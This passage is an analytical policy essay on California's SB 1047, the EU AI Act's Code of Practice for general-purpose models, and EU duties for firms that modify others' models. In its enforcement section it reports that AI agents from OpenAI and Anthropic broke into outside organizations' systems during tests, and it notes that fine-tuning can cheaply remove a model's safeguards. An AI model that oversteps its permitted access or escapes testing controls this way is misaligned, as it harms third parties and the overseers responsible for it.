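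The Assembly committee supported the bill but doubted that developers could guarantee the safety of modified models. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing how its models behave. That is about one part in 65 million of the original training data. Yet a developer might have had to guarantee the safety of changes involving up to nearly a third as much training as the original. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. The EU later had to decide when a firm that modifies a model takes over the legal duties for it.

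Wiener had promised to clarify that open-source developers would not be liable for substantially fine-tuned models, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The final text partly fulfilled this promise by requiring reasonable care instead of assurance and excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. But developers would still have had to plan for what others might do to a model, including removing its safeguards.

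The final definition of a modified copy appears to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that worried the committee. A developer could hardly have relied on this gap, since its protocol still had to address every kind of modification.

In a joint letter with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, two organizations that work on open models, Mozilla (2024) wanted responsibility to depend on each party's ability to cause or prevent harm. Anthropic used a similar principle to reach a different answer about whether the original developer should be held responsible. It wrote that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from misusing a laptop, while a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so the developer owes some duty to prevent catastrophic misuse. This argument works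 well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less well for an open-weight model, because someone else can train the refusals away.

### Open weights and the "kill switch"

Critics said the shutdown duty would end open-weight releases, which a developer cannot withdraw. Y Combinator warned of a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a *Fortune* op-ed in early August that developers would hesitate to build on models that someone might switch off, and that the bill would hurt universities and small companies most. Li also had a startup, World Labs, backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

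Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control and that he had amended the bill to make this "crystal clear". Despite his attempt, the text was still far from clear. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an early June amendment that exempted models offered under a license open to anyone. The committee's summary later that month did not include the exemption. Full shutdown meant shutting down "a covered model", and the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to modified copies. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out the same problem in August, having read this part of the bill more carefully than the bill's supporters had.

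The final text fixed the problem by limiting the shutdown duty to covered models "controlled by a developer". After that change, the claim that the duty would end open-weight releases was false.

Liability was a more serious threat to open weights, and the amendments did not remove it. A careful developer would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards from an openly released model. The bill prohibited the release if the model without safeguards posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the August amendments, an industry coalition argued in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that the bill still made open release of large models untenable. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of standards that did not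 yet exist.

Existing models were below the bill's threshold, so it would not have stopped any of the open releases that startups were using in 2024. Nobody could have determined from the text alone whether it would have stopped a later release, because that depended on how dangerous the model turned out to be and how courts interpreted "reasonable care". If Meta had stopped releasing large models because of that uncertainty, startups with no duties under the bill would still have lost a source of models they depended on.

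### Who wanted the bill

Most of the leading developers did not act as though SB 1047 would protect them from competition. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter of August 21, arguing that Congress and federal agencies should handle national security risks and that state rules could drive engineers and companies out of California. OpenAI said little about how the bill's safety duties would work in practice. Wiener's remark that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", reported in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), was only a slight exaggeration.

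A year earlier, Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. OpenAI was now opposing a state bill much milder than that proposal. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI wanted only a federal regulator, but Congress was not close to creating one.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters raising concerns, ThePrint reported, and Microsoft wrote to lawmakers, according to LAist. Meta's position fits its interest in open models. The others had less to fear from the rules on open weights, so their opposition is harder to reconcile with a plan to burden smaller rivals. They may have preferred no binding rule to one they could afford to follow.

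Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the perjury rule would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech", but the same letter cited opposition from "nearly every major developer and investor". The firm never fully explained why big companies would oppose a bill that helped them. Big companies can misjudge their interests, and a rule can help them even if they dislike it. But the argument would be more convincing if they had supported the bill.

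Anthropic's position changed over the summer. On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form" and promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed amendments. It wanted developers to publish safety protocols but did not want the state to decide what was in them. Under its proposal, the state would mostly enforce honesty before a catastrophe, and afterward a poor protocol would count against the developer in court. Anthropic also asked legislators to eliminate the Frontier Model Division and to set a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was higher.

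Legislators agreed to much of this. They dropped the division, narrowed the penalties, made the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, and added a $10 million floor. They kept mandatory audits, the 72-hour deadline that Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and a requirement that cloud companies collect information about customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model. In a second letter, on August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign.

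Anthropic could fairly be called an opponent of SB 1047 in July, but it neither opposed the final bill nor supported it enthusiastically. Some later accounts leave out this change and list the company simply as an opponent.

The letters are better evidence that Anthropic wanted to weaken the bill than that it wanted to shut out competitors. Anthropic asked for less state power over its own conduct and for a cost floor that would spare smaller firms, and it got some of both. The weaker bill was not necessarily worse for the public, because Anthropic had a plausible reason for wanting flexibility. It had taken months to write its own safety policy and still found ambiguities when it first used the policy. A state agency might have made worse mistakes and been slow to correct them.

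The final version of SB 1047 would still have affected companies that already had safety policies, because it would have made their promises enforceable. Anthropic noted that some developers had no such policy, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing then prevented a company from making misleading statements about its tests. For companies like Anthropic, though, much of the work the bill required was already familiar.

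Elon Musk wrote in late August that California should probably pass the bill. His company xAI was building large models, so the bill would probably have applied to it too. Deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also endorsed the bill. The groups that sponsored it were nonprofits, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) objected above all to the bill's size test. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Andrew Ng and other critics of licensing had also wanted governments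 to regulate uses of AI instead of models.

Newsom's first objection, that the bill covered too few dangerous small models, is nearly the opposite of the venture capitalists' complaint that it covered too many small developers. A law written to cover those models would have had to bind more small companies. Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation, but he did not explain how a broader law would avoid that.

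In his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom was saying the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also regretted that the governor had not raised these points while legislators could still amend the bill.

But Newsom had found a real weakness in the bill. The $100 million threshold that protected startups would also have exempted any dangerous models they built for less. A small model trained on biological data, for example, might help someone make a weapon and cost far less than that. The state agency could have lowered the threshold for the number of operations, but the dollar threshold would still have exempted that model. The Assembly committee had recognized a similar problem in June. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and models of that size proved dangerous,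 only the legislature could bring them back under the law.

One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the technology industry's power. The industry had lobbied hard, and the veto left it with no binding state rule. But Newsom's message and the companies' letters can't show whether lobbying changed his mind or he had doubts of his own.

Newsom remained open to state regulation. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and on the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li was one of them. A year later, while the legislature was considering Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill without the hesitation it had expressed in its 2024 letters.

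## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Union already had a binding law on the same kind of model. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and a year later it began to impose duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act states those duties in a few short articles. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, describes in much more detail how developers can fulfill them. Companies lobbied for months over the Code's text, and then each had to decide whether to sign it.

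### A voluntary code for a binding law

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider, meaning a company that puts a GPAI model on the EU market. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Under Article 55, providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A company that modifies someone else's model can also become subject to some of these duties.

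The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters give all providers a way to show that they comply with Article 53, the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers covered by Article 55. Free and open-source models without systemic risk don't need the Code's standard documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

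Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. They follow a method the regulator has approved in advance, while other companies have to design and defend their own. That takes more lawyers, so the Code is more valuable to a small developer than to Google, if the small developer can follow it.

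### What the safety chapter requires

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Safety and Security chapter describes a routine that developers follow before every major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one.

The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out when it will test its models, how much risk it will accept and who in the company is responsible for what. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, gets an unredacted copy.

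The developer then identifies the risks, including four that every developer has to examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also has to look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and decide which of them are systemic. For each systemic risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers have to try hard to draw out what the model can do, because otherwise a dangerous model could look safe.

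Next, the developer compares the results with criteria it set in advance. In the wording published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to "deciding whether or not to proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model. The criteria must include measurable levels of risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and leave a safety margin. But the developer chooses the levels, so a company that wanted to do as little as possible would probably start by choosing lenient ones.

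Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is at least as safe as another model that already counts as a safe reference. The developer must know that reference model well. The Code treats a developer's own earlier models as meeting this requirement, which gives an established lab an advantage over a newcomer that has none. The newcomer might still be able to use an open-weight model for the comparison.

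The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model, with the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for the release. The report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. The AI Office reads the report but doesn't have to approve it, so the Code doesn't create a licensing system. The public may see very little, because a signatory publishes only summaries of its framework and report, and only when this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks.

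After release, the developer keeps watching for problems. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for any safety incident.

Meeting these requirements takes staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides the internal work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and giving assurance that the process works. A company with thousands of employees probably already has separate departments for these. At a startup with 50 employees, the people who give the assurance may sit next to the people whose work they are checking. The publication also mentions proportionality, a general principle of EU law that ought to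 help the startup, and offers a detailed checklist.

### How much of this was new

CSET wrote that the safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", but this is truer of some parts than of others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous capabilities before the Code existed, so most of what the chapter requires would have been familiar to them.

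The larger change was that outsiders could now check labs' safety work. Before the Code, a lab could rewrite its framework whenever it liked and decide whether to invite outside testers. Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted documents, use outside testers by default and report incidents by a deadline. The Code also covers risks that some labs' frameworks left out. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracked, and three months later the Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks.

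So the Code required more than its signatories already did, which counts against the charge that it was diluted. But it required more new work from companies that had done less. xAI, for example, had published only a draft framework when it signed the safety chapter, and published a final one a few weeks later.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI was publicly explaining how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code. That explanation doesn't show whether OpenAI changed its practices to fit the Code or the Code allowed it to continue as before.

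### The cost for a small developer

The Code makes some allowances for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which are slightly larger. They can comply in simplified ways, the Commission may exempt them from some of the reporting, and they can ask the AI Office for help with evaluations. They still have to assess their models. This makes sense as safety policy, because a model that can help to build a weapon is equally dangerous whatever the size of the company that made it.

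The cost of compliance is harder to estimate. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" AI system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of the system's value, plus up to €7,500 to verify compliance. But those figures are for products such as software for screening job applicants. They predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so they are almost useless for judging the burden on a frontier lab.

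As a rough calculation, suppose the safety chapter requires ten specialists at €250,000 each and €1 million a year for outside evaluators, a total of €3.5 million. A training run that just reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At €2 an hour, that run would cost about €14 million. The safety work would add 25% to its cost, compared with 0.35% for a €1 billion run.

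The 25% figure overstates the burden because a developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. It also relies on a guess about the number of specialists. But the EU threshold, unlike the one in SB 1047, has no minimum cost, so a much smaller company can cross it. For developers just above the threshold, the case that regulation protects incumbents is therefore stronger in Europe than it was in California. A developer can avoid the safety chapter by training with less compute, but then it may not be able to compete with the leaders.

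### Who shaped the text

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts to write the Code with feedback from about 1,000 participants. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Companies that build large models could attend special workshops with the experts who led the drafting, while other participants mostly submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them.

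Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the organizations invited to the special workshops. About 350 other organizations had no access to those workshops, and sources told the campaigners that the minutes never reached them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials said that only minor changes were still possible. Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders".

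Google and the campaigners were both right, Google about the headcount and the campaigners about access. A Commission spokesman told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could take part through the same channels, which is hard to reconcile with separate workshops for developers. The Commission had a decent reason to hold them, since developers know the most about how to test their models. Mistral and other European developers were also on the list, so the privilege was not limited to large American companies.

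The criticism continued in June, when *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting came to an end. The two campaign groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about consultancies the Commission had hired to support the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that one of them, Wavestone, had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and had won a Microsoft partner award. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants organized meetings and summarized comments, while the experts did the drafting.

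The changes between drafts are stronger evidence than the guest lists. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the second draft with the third, which appeared in March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers had to assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to get adequate information |
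| Output that infringes copyright | A ban on infringing uses of the model | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for the change on discrimination. Members of the European Parliament protested to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that legislators had agreed on, ANSA (2025) reported. EU officials denied that industry pressure had weakened the Code, according to Dawn.

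This comes closer to the standard of proof set by Carpenter and Moss than most accusations of capture in AI policy. The companies asked for something specific and got it. But the experts may have agreed with them on the merits, since discrimination by AI often comes from how people use a model. The final Code leaves discrimination off its list of compulsory risks, although developers still have to consider risks to fundamental rights.

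The companies seem to have fought less over catastrophic risk than over copyright. A nonprofit source told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final Code, partly because the drafters merged some. The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with the exceptions described above.

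A later dispute concerns whether the Code dilutes the Act's requirements. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy used to develop their models, while the Code allegedly allows exceptions. The EU Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 after a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. If the complaint is correct, a company could follow the Code and still do less than the law requires.

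There is much less evidence that the companies were trying to entrench themselves. In the lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory describes, Meta, Google and Microsoft wanted lighter duties for themselves, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The campaigners were looking for evidence of dilution, so they might have missed a request for heavier duties on smaller rivals. But such a request seems unlikely, because the companies were telling the Commission that the same duties would stifle innovation.

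### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Cohere of Canada and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Many of the others are small. An earlier version of the list also included Accexible, a small firm. The large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list.

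Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta could easily have afforded the paperwork, so if the Code protected large companies from small ones, signing would have been the easiest way for Meta to benefit. But Meta had other reasons not to sign. It released its Llama models with open weights and faced claims that it had trained them on pirated books, and the Code's copyright chapter asks developers to exclude known piracy sites from the data they collect from the web.

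xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said that this part of the Code promoted safety, but that other parts would damage innovation and that the copyright rules were an overreach. This is awkward for the entrenchment argument. xAI was two years old and was trying to catch up with the leaders, and it accepted the chapter that is supposed to hold challengers back. It objected to the chapters that apply to everyone. But xAI was a very rich challenger, and its choice is a poor guide to what a startup with €20 million could manage.

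Copyright may be the more serious barrier to entry. Established developers collected much of their data when fewer websites blocked their crawlers, and they can pay publishers for more. A newcomer starts under stricter rules and with less money. But established developers lobbied against those rules, so if the rules protect them, it is probably not by design.

A company can dislike a legal duty and still sign the Code as the least burdensome way to meet it. On July 3, 2025, a week before the Code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to delay parts of the Act for two years, including the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and Mistral was one of the first companies to sign the Code. OpenAI's or Google's signature is likewise weak evidence that the company wanted the law. Google signed while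 complaining that the Act and the Code could slow down European AI.

Mistral's request to delay the Act is stronger evidence than its signing of the Code. A smaller developer wanted to postpone the Act's burden, as one would expect if the rules were harder on challengers. But Airbus and ASML, both large companies, also asked for a delay.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, nobody could be fined for breaking these rules. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask for a model to be withdrawn, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For firms with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which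 is 30% of turnover for a firm with €50 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a small firm is unlikely to pay that much, but its investors may still notice the maximum.

Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. This favors companies already in the market, as the 1938 airline law did, but the advantage is small because AI models go out of date quickly.

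The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It did not change the August 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models. So companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring got much of the delay that European business had asked for, while OpenAI and Mistral did not.

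The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", which leave it some of the discretion that made the licensing proposals risky for newcomers. The office is also understaffed. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that it had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the office should focus on the few providers with the most capable models. If it does, the leading labs will receive most of the scrutiny.

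On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

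OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both were investigated even though they had signed the whole Code. During tests in the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organizations. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient.

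The AI Office may not be able to do much about these incidents. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told Constantin's outlet that this exemption covers testing before release. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts had raised similar doubts in September. If they are right, the AI Office can question a lab closely about the models it sells but has much less power over the tests in which the agents broke out.

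## EU duties for firms that modify someone else's model

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on each model's provider. Many small companies fine-tune an existing model instead of training one from scratch, and their costs under the Act depend largely on whether fine-tuning makes them providers too.

The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much a company must modify someone else's model before it takes on duties of its own. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that come before a law's articles) says those duties should be limited to the modification. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) took the recital to cover fine-tuning in general. Under that reading, nearly every startup that adapts a model would have become a provider. The Commission rejected this reading in July 2025, about two weeks before the duties took effect.

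### The one-third test

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

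For ordinary fine-tuning, this comes down to a comparison of data. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens and the modifier trains them on d more, the modifier crosses the threshold when

$$6Pd > \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6PD, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad d > \tfrac{D}{3}$$

The Commission wanted a threshold relative to the original model's training compute so that the model's size would not affect which modifiers are covered. Training on the same new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so firms that modify large models reach an absolute threshold, like the 3 × 10^25 operations in SB 1047, with less new data.

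The test applies only to firms other than the original developer, which can retrain its own model as much as it likes without the Commission treating the result as a new model. This is a limited privilege, since the original developer already has all the duties and must keep its documents up to date. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had the same one-third threshold but was less explicit about how the test treats the original developer.

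If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the Commission uses a legal threshold instead. The threshold is 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk. Otherwise it is 10^23, the level above which the Commission usually considers a model general-purpose. The modifier becomes a provider once its modification uses a third of that amount of compute.

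| Original model | Its training compute | Modifier's threshold if it knows this | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| No systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

In the first row, not knowing the original model's training compute lowers the threshold by a factor of 30. At the computing prices assumed earlier for the EU threshold, it falls from about €1.4 million to about €46,000, which a small startup might well spend. Developers have to record their computing resources for the authorities, but the European Commission doesn't list that figure among what they must tell companies that build on their models. A developer can therefore make it harder for modifiers to stay below the threshold by withholding the figure. If the model is open-weight, the modifier can count the parameters and needs only the number of training tokens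 to estimate the compute.

### Three modifiers

Suppose a startup fine-tunes an open-weight model with 50 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 10 trillion tokens using 3 × 10^24 operations. The startup trains it on another 50 million tokens of customer-service conversations. This takes 1.5 × 10^19 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original compute, and costs about €20. The startup doesn't become a provider of the model and has no duties under the general-purpose rules. Even under the fallback threshold, it would need more than 2,000 times as much compute to become a provider.

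The startup may still have duties for its product, because the Act regulates AI systems separately from models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a company selling a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. If the startup instead sold a tool for screening job applicants, the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, and the startup would have to declare the tool's accuracy. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out that test results for one fine-tuned version don't describe the next, so a startup that keeps retraining may need to test its training method as a whole. For methods like those in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing, so even a small firm can run one.

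A second firm starts from the same model and puts it through heavy reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the firm adjusts it according to the results. This takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations and costs about €2 million. Because the firm has used half as much compute as the original training, it becomes a provider. It must document its changes for the authorities and for companies that build on the new model, apply a copyright policy to the data it added, and publish a summary of those data. The European Commission expressly limits these duties to the modification, so the firm doesn't have to account for the original 10 trillion tokens. If the firm is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

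The new model stays below the threshold for systemic risk because the two rounds of training total only 4.5 × 10^24 operations. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer builds on, much as California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning, so the firm would have crossed the threshold if its own training had used more than 7 × 10^24 operations.

The firm might escape even its limited duties, depending on how it counts compute. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, and the rest into adjusting the model. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", but its guidelines don't settle whether that includes the attempts. If it doesn't, and the attempts took half of the firm's compute, its total would be only 25% of the original compute and it wouldn't be a provider. The guidelines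 also allow estimates to be off by up to 30%.

The third firm modifies a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, using 1.2 × 10^25 of its own at a cost of about €17 million. Because that is 40% of the original compute, the firm becomes a provider, and the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The firm must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the Act's safety duties for such models. It can use the Code of Practice to show that it meets them. Its documentation and copyright duties still cover only the modification, but the guidelines do not limit the safety duties in this way. This makes sense, because nobody can test a modification separately from the model it changed. The firm may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

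Suppose this firm uses only 5 × 10^24 operations, costing about €7 million. If it knows the original figure, it has used 17% of that and takes on no duties. If it doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the fallback makes it a provider with all the safety duties. At the rough €3.5 million a year assumed earlier, a year of safety work would add half to the cost of the run. This is the only case where the test could seriously hurt a mid-sized challenger.

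### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases its model openly is exempt from some duties, and this probably also applies to a firm that became a provider by modifying a model. Exempt providers don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because the European Commission reasons that published weights reveal little about copyright compliance or training data.

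The license must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. In the Commission's reading, a license does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to get separate permission. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertisements. It may sell optional services or a premium version and restrict uses that would seriously endanger the public.

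The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. So the reinforcement-learning firm could publish its weights and owe only the copyright policy and the summary, while the third firm would keep all its duties. The exemption also has a downside for small firms, since an exempt provider does not have to give documentation to the startups that build on its model.

### How much doubt remains

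Some lawyers and researchers doubt that a small firm can rely on the one-third figure. It is only an indicator, and the legal test is still whether the change is significant, which Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes must be judged case by case. The Commission is firmer in its questions and answers, where it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third. Neither the guidelines nor these answers are binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that gaps in the definitions still leave it unclear who has a provider's duties in complex cases.

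This doubt is mostly theoretical for the startup with the €20 fine-tune. The startup would have duties only if the Commission applied a threshold more than 60,000 times lower than the one it has set, and those duties would be limited to some paperwork about 50 million tokens. A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model has more reason to worry, because it could have either no duties or the full set, depending on how the same question is resolved.

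The 2026 amendments to the Act that Mayer Brown describes leave the modifier test unchanged, but the test matters more now that enforcement has started. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether they meet the criteria. The office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, draft rules on fines would restart the five-year limitation period after each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years. They would also let companies see the case file only through outside advisers. Google can pay for such advisers more easily than a firm that became a provider without realizing it.

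### Cheap changes that remove safeguards

The opposite criticism is that the test misses dangerous changes because they take almost no compute. According to figures the California Assembly committee cited on SB 1047, fine-tuning with one 65-millionth as much data as the original training can start to change a model's behavior. The EU threshold is more than 20 million times higher. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example that would matter to patients regardless of the compute used, in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%.

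*A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to judge a modification. Regulators can compare the model's capabilities or individual answers before and after the change, or they can use proxies such as compute and data. The European Commission (2025) says this research informed its guidelines. It chose a proxy because it wanted a test that companies could easily apply and because it expects modifications that reach its threshold to change a model significantly. It concedes that few modifications may reach the threshold today and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

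A behavioral test would probably catch more removed safeguards, but every startup would have to run it to learn whether it was a provider. That burden is a good reason to use compute to decide who does the paperwork, but a weaker reason to use it for the safety duties, since the danger of a modified model has little to do with what the modification cost. The Commission can also look beyond the compute threshold, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough to make a modifier a provider. It could apply this rule to someone who removes safeguards for €20, although the guidelines give no such example, and a person who does so to misuse the model is unlikely to notify the Commission.

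Compute is also hard for outsiders to check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November 2026 open letter that objects to the most demanding duties depending on providers' own declarations and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

Another option is to give the original developer more responsibility. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists possible duties, such as limiting how much fine-tuning customers can do. This can work only when the developer hosts the model.

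### Who answers for a modified open-weight model

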